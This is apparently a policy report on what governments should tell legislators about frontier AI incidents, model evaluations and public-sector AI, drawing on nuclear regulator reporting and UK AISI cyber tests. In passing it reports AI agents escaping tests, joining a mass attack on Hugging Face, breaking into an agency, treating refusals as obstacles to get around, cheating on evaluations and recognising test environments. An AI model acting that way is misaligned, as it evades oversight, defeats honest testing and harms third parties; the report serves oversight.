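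Because there are so few companies, a report can't give legislators much detail and also reliably protect a developer's identity, however the figures are arranged. The laws of California and New York promise anonymity, which would be easier to protect if the agencies were reporting on thousands of hospitals. Legislators in both states will have to accept either that readers can sometimes identify a company or that the published report will contain little detail.

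### Why three incidents might become nine

Suppose the Office had counted only three incidents the year before. The rise from three to nine could mean that models had become more dangerous, but several more ordinary causes would produce the same figures.

If the number of known incidents rises, developers may have looked harder for them, as OpenAI did in the review that uncovered the Medicare breach. If every developer did a similar review in 2027, the number of known incidents could triple without any more break-ins taking place.

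The legislature may have widened the definition of an incident. If California began to count thefts of model weights that hurt nobody, the total would rise in the first year even if thefts were no more common.

A rise in reported incidents may mean only that the agency has caught up on its reviews. California's report counts incidents by when the Office reviewed them. If six incidents occur each year, but the Office reviews only three in the first year and catches up in the second, the reported count will rise from three to nine. The Office has had backlogs in other work. An analysis for the California Legislature found that 23 of the Office's after-action reports on disasters were still unfinished, some dating from 2017. Reviewing a few AI incidents should be quicker than completing those reports.

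Chance can also produce a large jump when the numbers are this small. If the true rate had not changed and each of the 12 incidents over the two years was independent of the others, nine or more would still fall in the second year about 7% of the time. Incidents at one company are often not independent, since a single faulty monitoring tool could cause all five at Developer A. This makes a large jump even more likely without a general increase in danger.

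Finally, people may have used the models more. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a raw count of incidents combines the amount of use, how often harm occurs for a given amount of use, and how likely an incident is to come to light. The paper uses self-driving cars as a test case because companies that test them on California's roads must report collisions, and the state also has records of the miles driven. Researchers can therefore calculate a collision rate per mile and check whether incidents collected from the news show the same pattern.

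News coverage was an incomplete record of incidents. Abraham and colleagues found 75 self-driving incidents in a public database covering more than ten years. Incidents were reported after an average of 170 days, and more than half of the months had no recorded incidents. For fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio), the researchers had no equivalent of miles driven, so they estimated use from a weak substitute, the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular tools on GitHub, a website for sharing software.

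Frontier developers are in a better position to calculate an incident rate, because they know how much their models run. Suppose that a developer's agents worked for 10 million hours in the first year and 60 million in the second, and that incidents rose from three to nine. The rate would have fallen by half, from 0.3 to 0.15 per million hours. Lawmakers should see both the number of incidents and the rate. A lower rate suggests that safeguards are improving, but the number still matters if any one incident could be catastrophic, because the public faced three times as many.

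Abraham and colleagues conclude that statistical models alone can't show whether a type of incident is spreading, and they recommend that panels of experts judge this from whatever data exist. The experts would place each type in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through rapid growth to "rare and mitigated". The first label includes the word "evidenced" because finding no incidents may only mean that nobody could detect them. An annual report could include this kind of judgment, as long as it named the experts and their evidence.

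The report's wording would need care because reporters will repeat it. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database called deepfake fraud "a default business model" in a blog post. Four days later, the Guardian ran a headline saying a "study" had found that such fraud was happening on an industrial scale. A government report would carry more authority than a blog post, so an imprecise sentence in it could do more damage.

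### What the report should contain

Along with the total, lawmakers need information about each of these explanations, how bad the incidents were, and whether anyone has fixed the causes. The table compares these items with what California requires developers to put in an incident report.

| Item | What lawmakers need | Must developers in California report it? |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The legal test, any change since last year, and the rule for counting repeated failures | No, the agency supplies it |
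| Exposure | How many developers and models the law covers, and how much the models ran | No |
| Delay | The time from incident to discovery, and from discovery to notice | Only the date of the incident |
| Severity | Who suffered harm, and how much | Only if it appears in the short description |
| Cause | What failed, and how sure the agency is | No |
| Corrective action | What the developer changed, and whether anyone checked | No |
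| Open cases | Incidents still under review, including those from earlier years | No, the agency supplies it |

A developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, but the law does not require the report to give the date of discovery, so the Office can't tell from the required information whether the developer met the deadline. The Office could ask for the date on its form, though a developer would have no clear duty to answer. New York's office is better placed, because New York State Senate's *Rulemaking authority* (2026) allows it to consider further reporting requirements, including "post-critical safety incident information". It could use that power to require a discovery date, a cause and a list of repairs.

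Dates need definitions too. In the European Commission's reporting template, companies give the dates an incident started and ended and the date they detected it. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the "end" might be the day the company repaired the system or the day the harm stopped. They also mention the option of marking each date as known, estimated or unknown. With nine incidents, an agency could list all nine delays from shortest to longest without naming a company. The list would be more informative than an average, which one very late report could distort.

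Incidents are hard to count. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and most people would call that one incident. But if the same fault lets agents escape from tests on five different days, an agency could reasonably count one incident or five. Sidhu and colleagues list this among the field's unsolved problems. An agency can be useful without solving it, but it has to choose a rule, explain it and keep to it. If the definition changes, the agency should count one year's incidents under both definitions, so that lawmakers can see how much of any rise comes from the change.

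When the report describes an incident's severity, it should include harm to people and organisations that never used the model. The Commission's template focuses on harm to users, while the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, proposes a wider list that includes businesses and children. The wider list works much better for recent break-ins. For example, an AI agent broke into Services Australia because the agency ran a website that the agent could use.

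Sidhu and colleagues describe a method for sorting the causes of AI agent incidents into three categories: faults in the system, such as in its training; circumstances, such as which tools the agent could use; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misreading a request. These categories would help lawmakers because, for example, if most incidents came from agents with access to tools they did not need, a committee could ask why developers gave them that access. Causes will often be uncertain when the report is due, so an agency should record how confident it is in each one and correct the entry later if it was wrong.

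### The nuclear reports to Congress

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) already reports in much this way. It regulates nuclear power plants and many industrial and medical uses of radioactive material. Under section 208 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, it must tell Congress about "abnormal occurrences", which are unscheduled events that it considers significant for public health or safety. It reported quarterly until a 1995 law made the report annual. The report goes to the Speaker of the House, the President of the Senate and the committees that oversee the agency, according to an NRC staff paper, and the agency announces the report's publication in the Federal Register.

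The NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences* for the 2025 fiscal year, published in June 2026, lists nine events, none at a power plant. Four were medical treatments that delivered radiation to the wrong place or used the wrong substance. The others include the loss of a radioactive source and high doses to two workers who had left an unshielded bucket of radioactive waste on the floor near them. The previous year's report appears to have been similar in length, since one of its events was numbered six on the list from state regulators.

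The NRC publishes its threshold in advance and reprints it in each report. Much of it is numerical, such as an unintended dose of 250 millisieverts or more to an adult in a year. Some criteria don't require an injury. The lost source, an industrial imaging device that disappeared from a vehicle overnight, qualified because of how radioactive it was. By contrast, California and New York count the theft of model weights as an incident only if somebody dies or is hurt.

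Each entry gives the date and place, what happened, the probable consequences, the cause, the steps taken to prevent a repeat, and whether the case is open or closed. Four of the nine cases were still open. The entry on the bucket records that workers had ignored safety procedures and that the NRC proposed a $72,000 penalty. It also records that the company estimated a dose of 2,400 millisieverts to one worker's skin, while the NRC's inspectors thought 560 to 1,350 was more likely. An AI agency could likewise show where its findings differ from a developer's account.

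An appendix to the NRC's report corrects entries from earlier reports. After a patient in Florida suffered severe effects from a misdirected treatment in 2024, the NRC first blamed human error. In the next report, it explained that staff had followed the proper procedure and that the cause was an undetected path through the patient's blood vessels. Without the correction, Congress might have concluded that hospitals needed stricter rules for their staff.

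Another appendix is for events that fall below the threshold but have attracted heavy media coverage, or that Congress or the public consider serious. It was empty in 2025, but a similar one would be very useful for AI. California's Office could use it to describe the Hugging Face breach and explain why the Office didn't count it. Lawmakers could then judge whether the definition was too narrow.

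The NRC normally names the facility, which the state AI laws would not allow. But an anonymous account can still be informative. In one entry, New York's health department withheld a hospital's name and location, citing state law, but Congress still learned the dose, the probable cause and the retraining that followed. Anonymity is easier to preserve for hospitals, though, because New York has far more of them than the United States has frontier developers.

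The reports can also include events late. Three of the nine events in the 2025 report took place in 2023. A hospital or clinic had reported two of them within months, but the NRC took about two years to recognise that they met the threshold. The agency has since arranged more frequent checks of its database. An AI agency could make the same mistake, so its report should give both the year each incident occurred and the year the agency counted it.

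Critics of the NRC have also found worrying events below its reporting threshold. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, counted 14 "near-misses" at American nuclear plants in 2010, based on special inspections that the agency had opened after safety or security problems. Under the current criteria, a special inspection does not by itself put an event in the annual report, although a higher-level investigation does. Power plants can therefore have safety or security problems in a year when the NRC reports to Congress that no event at a plant met the criteria.

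The NRC tells Congress promptly about significant events, so its annual report to Congress can concentrate on causes and repairs. California's lawmakers have no right to prompt notice, so their annual report has to include urgent news as well.

### Should the report include near misses?

The case for including near misses is unusually strong for frontier AI. The state laws set such a high threshold that an agency could report zero incidents for years, which would give lawmakers no trend to follow. Near misses are more common and often have the same causes as disasters. A record of failed attempts, such as the one before the Medicare breach, might have shown that AI agents were treating a refusal as an obstacle to get around.

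Some researchers want developers to report every incident and near miss, however small. According to Sidhu and colleagues, these researchers argue that harms that look trivial individually can be severe in total. The objection is that such a broad duty creates work for companies and for the officials who must read their reports. NASA's confidential reporting system for American aviation receives roughly 100,000 reports a year and needs trained analysts to interpret them. Legislators sent even a few hundred pages on harmless chatbot errors would probably stop reading before they reached the important case.

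Reporting near misses could also make careful companies look bad. A developer that checks its agents' logs every day will find many more failed escapes than one that never checks. If newspapers rank companies by the number of near misses, the first company will rank worse and have a reason to check less often.

Separating the developer's duty to report to the agency from the agency's duty to report to lawmakers resolves much of this dispute. An agency can collect reports of hundreds of near misses and tell lawmakers about only the few that matter. The NRC includes an event at a reactor in its report to Congress if its analysts estimate that the event raised the chance of core damage to at least one in 1,000, even if no damage followed. It can also include a series of minor events that together raise a major safety concern.

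Nobody can yet calculate a comparable probability for an AI agent that escapes from a test, because there is no agreed way to estimate how often the remaining safeguards would fail. The threshold for AI would have to be described in words rather than set as a number. An agency could report a near miss individually when only one safeguard was left, or when luck prevented the harm, which is close to the test in Representative Moran's bill. Other near misses could appear as totals for each type of failure, alongside the number of hours agents had run.

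The report can be short. The NRC describes its nine events in 12 pages. If an AI agency received reports of 200 near misses in a year, it could summarise them in one table and describe the worst five in a paragraph each. The report should also state how many developers reported none, since a company that runs thousands of agents and records no near misses may not be looking for them.

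## What should an annual report say about model evaluations?

An annual report should list the frontier models that the government tested and those it could not, explain each important result in words a legislator can use, and record what the government did about it. Governments learn a good deal from evaluations but are required to share very little of it with legislators. The UK's AISI tests models only because companies let it, and MPs learn the results from blog posts, ministers' answers and newspapers. California and the EU receive documents from developers, but neither has to pass them on to lawmakers.

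### What governments learn, and by what right

AISI has no legal power to demand a model. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, developers agreed to submit new models for testing, but within months AISI could not get access to some of them. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the Commons science committee asked the next government to name the developers that had refused and to report their reasons.

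Access later improved. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the US to test Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of "only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, before their release (Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

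The arrangement broke down on 1 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first, although it had given access to similar American organisations. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time that AISI had missed the pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that AISI might also miss new models from both companies, because the White House had reportedly asked the companies to let US agencies test first. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that AISI had resumed testing frontier models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

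It is still unclear who stopped the tests. Infosecurity Magazine wrote that the Trump administration had "blocked" testers outside the US, which is stronger than the request Kelly describes. The answer affects what Parliament should do, because a legal right of access, which the Business Committee has called for, would help against a reluctant company but might not help much against an order from the company's own government.

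MPs had to rely on the press for news of the refusal. The Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked Andy Burnham about it at Prime Minister's Questions after the Financial Times had reported it. In the reply quoted in LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*, Burnham did not explain why Anthropic had refused. Committees have struggled too. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Business Committee, complained in a letter that AISI took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then proposed a date when members would be away (Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). Three days earlier, the science committee's chair had written to Narayan to ask how confident the government was in developers' own pre-release tests (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026)). The government could include that information in an annual report, so that committees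 would not have to ask for it.

California's Office of Emergency Services has a legal right to information, but only as developers themselves report it. SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The Legislature has no right to see these summaries. The law restricts them to staff who need to know, and the clause that lets the Office forward incident reports and employees' warnings to lawmakers doesn't mention the summaries. The safety documents that developers publish are a poor substitute because they may appear long after a company has started using a model internally.

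In the EU, developers that have signed the code of practice promise to send the AI Office a model report before they put a model on the market. The report sets out the model's risks, how the developer tested for them, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. Developers normally update it at least every six months for their most capable models. The AI Act also allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself in certain circumstances and to demand access to do so, a power AISI lacks. The code does not require anyone to send model reports to the European Parliament. Its members can read a summary if the developer publishes one, but developers have to do so only where it is needed to assess or reduce the risks.

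Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits from 2028. While an evaluation measures what a model does, an auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it had promised and described the results honestly. Illinois legislators will benefit only if they receive the auditors' findings, so any state that requires audits should also require a summary of the findings in its annual report.

Most other governments would have less to put in such a report. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries from public information and found that most were relatively well prepared in setting up institutions but weaker in technical evaluation and in verifying companies' claims.

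### From a test score to two sentences

The best-known cyber test from the AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how much explanation a result needs. It simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from looking around to taking full control, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts.

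A rise from three successes in ten attempts to six in ten a month later would not show a legislator that the model had become twice as dangerous. If every attempt had the same chance of success, three successes would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%. Six would be consistent with a rate from about 26% to 88%, which overlaps much of the first range. Even if both versions really succeeded 45% of the time, two sets of ten attempts would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

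The newer version was probably better, but the main evidence comes from a different test. The newer version completed a second simulated attack, on a network that includes industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had failed that test, and no other model had passed it.

The test also left out much of what a real attacker would face. The simulated network had no active defenders and lacked common security tools, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI had also told the model to attack and given it access to the network. On the other hand, AISI capped the computing available for each attempt, and the model's performance was still improving at the cap, so the score may understate what a well-funded attacker could do. The UK government has warned in *When AI leaves the lab* that tests in artificial settings give "a limited understanding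 of real-world use".

Accounts of an evaluation can easily omit these qualifications. *Britain sets AI safety standards*, an article from the American think tank CEPA, described the April evaluation as a warning that Mythos could hack into "previously secure critical infrastructure". AISI had concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems, and said it could not tell how the model would perform against well-defended ones.

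An annual report could put the result this way:

In spring 2026, two versions of Claude Mythos Preview were tested on a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over. The first version took control in three of ten attempts, and the second in six of ten. The testers had let the model into the network, which had no active defenders. The model could therefore probably attack a small, poorly protected organisation, but nobody knows how it would do against a well-defended one.

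The wording keeps the raw counts because "60%" would suggest more precision than ten attempts can support. The ranges can go in an appendix for committee staff who want them.

### What each entry should contain

A good test result can still mislead if the report covers only the models that companies agreed to hand over. The table shows how entries for two Anthropic models might look, based on what AISI and the press have published.

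| Item | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | Two, with results published in April and May 2026 | None before release |
| Access | Granted before deployment | Refused, with no public explanation at the time |
| Main cyber result | 3 of 10 attempts, then 6 of 10 | None |
| What the test left out | Active defenders and penalties for triggering alerts | Not applicable |
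| Danger threshold reached | AISI named none | Not assessed by AISI before release |
| Disagreement with the developer | AISI reported none | Not known |
| Government response | Letter to business leaders, 15 April | Not known |

The right-hand column is mostly empty, but it may be the more important of the two for Parliament, because it shows which model the government knew least about. The report should also give the dates on which AISI requested and received access to each model. If access came two days before release, there was little time for the testers to find problems or for the company to fix them.

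Each entry has to name the model version tested. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, some people thought Mythos Preview was barely better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 because they were relying on tests of an earlier version. Safeguards can also differ between versions. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI could not verify the safeguards on GPT-5.5 as OpenAI released it. "Tested before release" might therefore mean that AISI tested a model without the safeguards customers would encounter, or with safeguards the company later changed.

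Developers set their own thresholds, so a report telling legislators that a model stayed below "the threshold" should also say who set it and whether the government agrees with it.

Disagreements about a test are worth recording even when both sides are right. In December, AISI published a test in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra invented new methods of attack. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's adviser on cyberattacks, said that some British business networks could now be at risk. OpenAI replied that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. A legislator needs AISI's result to judge what happens if someone removes the safeguards or steals the model, and OpenAI's reply to judge the danger from ordinary customers.

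Finally, the report should connect findings to decisions. Two days after AISI published its April result, two ministers wrote to warn business leaders that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis (2026), in *AI cyber threats*). Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that they urged company boards to take responsibility for security. An annual report could say whether anyone checked that the boards did so. Without that, legislators would not know whether the warning had worked.

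### Can the tests be trusted?

Models can cheat on evaluations, which makes them look more skilful than they are if testers miss it. All the frontier models in one set of AISI cyber tests tried to cheat, for example by searching the internet for solutions, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

The opposite error is also possible, because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would in ordinary use. In an experiment this April, the AI Security Institute put an AI agent in a sealed environment on its research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite the precautions. Testers therefore can't assume that a model is unaware of them, though the experiment doesn't prove that the agent would have changed its behaviour. A report should say whether the testers looked for both problems and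 what they found. Caution matters most when a report describes a model as safe because it behaved well in tests.

Tests also become too easy. By May, Mythos Preview had solved the six longest tasks in AISI's main cyber set on every attempt, so those tasks could no longer show whether another model was better. AISI then built a harder test and expected to use it for several months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing. If next year's report gave only scores on the old tasks, it would show every leading model close to 100%, and legislators could conclude that progress had stopped.

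### Why a year is too long

AISI already publishes an overview of its findings, the Frontier AI Trends Report. The first edition, from December 2025, estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 AISI's internal estimate was 4.7 months, and by May two new models had clearly exceeded even that trend. A legislator relying on the December figure would have expected task length to grow a little less than threefold in a year, but at the February rate it would grow almost sixfold.

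Models are also replaced quickly. Anthropic had released two successors to Mythos Preview by September. If MPs first read about AISI's April test in a January 2027 report, the model tested would be two generations old. The National Cyber Security Centre has told organisations that cyber risk assessments made in 2025 or earlier are probably out of date.

An annual report can still help with matters that change slowly, such as which companies refuse access, how good the government's tests are and whether ministers act on the results. Legislators need short updates during the year about new dangers.

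The AI Security Institute's (AISI, 2026) letter to Prime Minister Burnham is a useful example. AISI wrote to him on 29 November about the growing use of AI to build the next generation of AI, and he quoted its conclusion to the Liaison Committee the next day. AISI believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but was "highly uncertain" (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). It also told him that companies increasingly use their most powerful models internally for months before releasing them, and may never release some of them, so governments may learn late what AI can do.

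According to Inc. Russia, AISI acknowledged in the letter that shortages of computing power or training data might slow progress, and much of its evidence came from the developers' own estimates. For example, Anthropic estimated that Claude did most of the work in 26% of the company's research tasks in August, up from less than 1% in February. Reports to legislators should label figures like this as the company's own, because no government has checked them.

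10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* explains that MPs saw the letter only because Prime Minister Burnham asked AISI to publish it. It appeared on the government's website at about 3.25 pm on the day of the hearing, so committee members had little or no time to study it before they questioned him. By then he had also seen major new test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the members had not seen because AISI did not publish them until the following day.

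Two rules would have helped. The first would require ministers to update the relevant committees within 30 days whenever AISI substantially changes an estimate or a developer refuses to give it a model. MPs would then have had the February estimate by the end of March instead of in May, and would have learned about Mythos 5.1 from the government by 1 October. The second would give the committee AISI's advice at least a day before any hearing at which a minister plans to rely on it.

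An annual report would add to what MPs can already read on AISI's website, though AISI publishes so often that it is reasonable to question the need for one. AISI chooses what to post there and when. Its posts also don't oblige a minister to explain what the government intends to do, which is the part of a report Parliament is best placed to question.

### Do published results help attackers or rivals?

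A published result could help a criminal choose the best model for an attack or show a hostile state how far ahead American companies are. The risk depends mainly on the amount of detail. AISI reported how often Mythos Preview succeeded but gave no instructions that someone could copy. Similarly, the government announced that the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules had risen from minutes to several hours between two generations of models (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*). The public can see from that figure that safeguards have improved, but the method should stay secret because it would help attackers.

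Withholding evaluation results would also protect the public only briefly. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute estimated that models anyone can download were four to seven months behind the best ones on cyber tasks, though it cautioned that downloadable models might take longer to match the latest jumps in ability. Criminals may therefore get similar abilities within the year whatever the government publishes, while a hospital that hears about the danger early has a few months to update its systems.

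Commercial rivalry is a bigger difficulty for the UK. As long as access is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a published result can withhold its next model from AISI, and its competitors may look better only because they have been tested less rigorously. AISI therefore has a reason to be gentle in what it publishes. Naming every developer that refuses access, as the science committee proposed in 2024, would make refusal damaging to a developer's reputation too. A company would then have to choose between having a mixed result published alongside its reply and being named to Parliament as having refused access.

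## What should ministers report about the state's own use of AI?

Ministers should tell the legislature which important decisions AI systems influence, how many people those decisions affect, how often the systems are wrong, and what they cost. Existing laws mostly produce lists of systems instead. US agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI for 2025, but the entries don't show how many people lost a benefit because of an AI system's mistake. The lists also leave out most military and intelligence uses, where mistakes can be deadliest.

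### Reporting on oneself

Ministers' reports on incidents or evaluations are usually mainly about a company, but a report on the state's own AI covers decisions for which the minister is responsible. A minister who reveals that a fraud detector wrongly flagged thousands of claimants admits a failure that opponents will use against the minister. The minister's department also holds most of the evidence, including case files, complaints and the contract.

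Few outsiders can check the department's account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told the Joint Committee on Human Rights in October 2025 that the UK lacks AI regulators for "large chunks of the public sector, like benefits and tax administration". The Information Commissioner can act if a department misuses personal data, but nobody has the job of checking whether its AI makes good decisions. Bad decisions can do great harm. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) cites failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological hardship; the Dutch case helped to bring down the country's government.

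Frontier AI laws don't make ministers report on the state's own use of AI, because they regulate the companies that develop models. None of the yearly reports under California's SB 53 has to cover how state agencies use AI. New York's office could raise the subject in its report but doesn't have to. All six duties in Australia's plan of 10 November fall on companies, and the bill that the UK's Business Committee wants is also aimed at developers. But the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI Bill in response to harm from public authorities' use of AI as well as from businesses.

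A separate California law requires the Department of Technology to send two legislative committees a yearly inventory of the "high-risk" automated decision systems in state agencies. For the first inventory, agencies judged for themselves which of their systems were high-risk. CalMatters reported in 2025 that the inventory listed none, even though the state's prison department scores inmates to predict whether they will reoffend.

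### The duties that exist

| Duty | What it counts | Who receives it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reports on live biometric identification | Decisions on police requests for permission | European Commission, which publishes totals | Sensitive operational details |
| EU register of high-risk systems | Systems that public authorities use | The public, except for a secure section | Military and national security systems |
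| US inventories | AI uses, from planned to recently retired | The White House budget office and the public | Defense Department, intelligence agencies, most basic research |
| US autonomous weapons report | Weapons approved, excused from review, under review or rejected | Congressional defense committees | Weapons that need no senior review |
| UK transparency standard | Algorithmic tools in central government | The public | Sensitive information |

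Article 5 of the EU AI Act restricts police use of "real-time" biometric identification in public places, which usually means comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Police may do this only where national law allows it and for a few purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing an imminent terrorist attack. They normally need prior permission from a court or independent authority, and they must notify two national regulators of each use. The regulators send the Commission yearly reports that include the number of decisions on requests for permission and their results, and the Commission publishes the combined figures.

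The number of permissions is a poor measure of the effect on the public. A week-long search of a railway station would count as one permission, even if the cameras scanned half a million faces and police stopped 30 people by mistake. A country that reports zero may have banned the practice, or its police may not have needed it that year. The Article doesn't require anyone to send a country's figures to its own parliament, although that parliament is best placed to question the police.

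Once the Act's rules on high-risk systems apply, public authorities will also have to register their use of these systems in an EU database. The public will be able to read most entries, but those for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control will go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. Legislators have no right to see that section, so they will know least about the systems that can lead to arrest or deportation.

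In the US, a presidential order started federal agencies' AI inventories in 2020, and Congress later made them a legal requirement. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, set the rules for the latest round. Agencies had to list the uses they were planning, testing or running, or had retired since the last inventory. They could report 20 common uses collectively, such as transcribing meetings and drafting documents. They could withhold an entry from the public where, for example, freedom of information law would allow it, but not to hide inefficiency or avoid embarrassment. The guidance doesn't require anyone to present the results to Congress.

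Congress receives a report on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated. Section 1066 of the 2025 defence authorisation act (U.S. Congress, *Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*) requires the Secretary of Defense to give the defense committees four lists every year until the end of 2029. They cover weapons that senior officials have approved, excused from review, begun to review or declined to approve. The first report was due on 31 December 2025, and the second is due a year later. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that, before the law passed, officials had said little in public about which weapons had gone through review.

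The title of section 1066 refers to "approval and deployment", but none of the four lists has to show where the military deployed a weapon, how often it used the weapon or whether the weapon hit the wrong target. Because the lists follow the Pentagon's own review process, they can also leave out weapons exempt from that process, such as supervised systems that shoot down missiles aimed at a ship.

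The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is mandatory for central government. Universidad de los Andes' *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* describes its two tiers, a plain summary for the public and a fuller account for experts. The UK government's *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* deliberately defines "algorithmic tool" broadly to cover complex algorithms as well as AI. Departments publish their records online, but the standard does not require a minister to present them to Parliament.

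The Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 published records in January 2025. The government then promised to publish a record by the end of the year for every relevant tool that departments had identified by March 2025. It met that target, and the total later reached 125. The promise did not cover tools that departments had not identified, or the public bodies attached to departments, many of which deal directly with the public.

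Even the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, did not mention the standard when a committee asked him about disclosure. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), the transcript of a February hearing, Narayan confirmed that departments are accountable for discriminatory results from AI they use. Baroness Chakrabarti then asked whether public or private bodies had to meet any mandatory conditions, such as disclosure, before using an AI system. On disclosure, Narayan talked about the laws that apply to developers and said he did not have "a single answer".

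### What audits of the registers found

The American inventories are the largest of these registers, and outsiders have examined them most closely. The Brookings audit, published in April 2026, compared three years of inventories and drew on interviews with current and former technologists from eight agencies. It found 445 uses that agencies had labelled "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision with serious consequences. Agencies must describe the safeguards for these uses once they are in operation, but more than 85% of the entries lacked some of the required information.

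A member of Congress couldn't tell from the federal inventory of AI uses whether most people harmed by high-impact AI systems can challenge the result. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tabulation by AI Analytics, counts only 16 high-impact uses with an appeal process. The true number could be much higher, because agencies left many answers blank and had to answer the question about appeals only for uses fully in operation.

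Agencies also apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement did not apply it to uses where AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. Customs and Border Protection, in the same department, labelled such uses high-impact while noting that AI was not the sole basis for action. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across 2024 and 2025 and found that 32 had lost their high-risk status, while eight had gained it. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department.

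Part of the problem is the test for high-impact AI, which depends on whether AI is the principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, agencies presumed 110 uses were high-impact and then decided they were not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policy, argues that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision than whether it is the principal basis. Her test would cover more systems, but it would give officials less room to argue that a human made the real decision.

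A change in how agencies report their AI use can be mistaken for a change in the use itself. NASA's reported total rose from 18 uses to 425 in a year, but the agency told FedScoop that its actual use had changed little and that it had started to include more research. Other agencies reported less than before. Friedler found that the Department of Veterans Affairs had removed details of how it protected veterans, which left her less confident that it was being careful.

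Even the overall growth rate is uncertain. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives a rise of 105%, from 1,757 uses in 2024. Brookings gives 69%, which implies a 2024 total of about 2,140. Late entries may explain the gap, because the official *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference* describes a 2024 list that was current only to mid-December. Some agencies still don't give each use a permanent number, which makes it hard to tell which entries are new.

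The 2025 inventories were late as well. The administration moved the publication deadline from 2 December to 28 January because of a 43-day government shutdown. EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2026) first appeared on 10 February, 13 days after the new deadline. The budget office did not publish a combined list until 14 April 2026.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, had found some of these faults earlier, when it compared the inventories of 23 civilian agencies with official guidance and told 15 of them to correct theirs. Both audits checked whether agencies had filled in the form properly, but neither could establish how many AI uses the agencies had failed to list, because that would require searching their contracts and computer systems.

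Australia requires agencies to publish a written statement about their use of AI rather than a list of uses. A year after publication became mandatory, a University of Sydney team found that many agencies' statements were hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S Centre's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026). Another Australian project, described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker*, saves and compares successive versions of the statements so that readers can see when an agency changes its wording without announcing it. A legislature could likewise require each annual report to show what has changed since the last one.

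### What a list of systems leaves out

Suppose a government department uses AI to choose housing benefit claims for fraud checks and stops payment while staff investigate. The table compares a typical register entry with a report on a year's decisions. All the figures are invented.

| Item | List of systems | Report of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Helps staff prioritise claims for review" | Same |
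| People affected | Not given | 400,000 claims scored, 20,000 flagged |
| Overrides | Not given | Staff dismissed 500 flags before stopping payment |
| Errors | Not given | 15,600 of the 19,500 stopped claims were correct |
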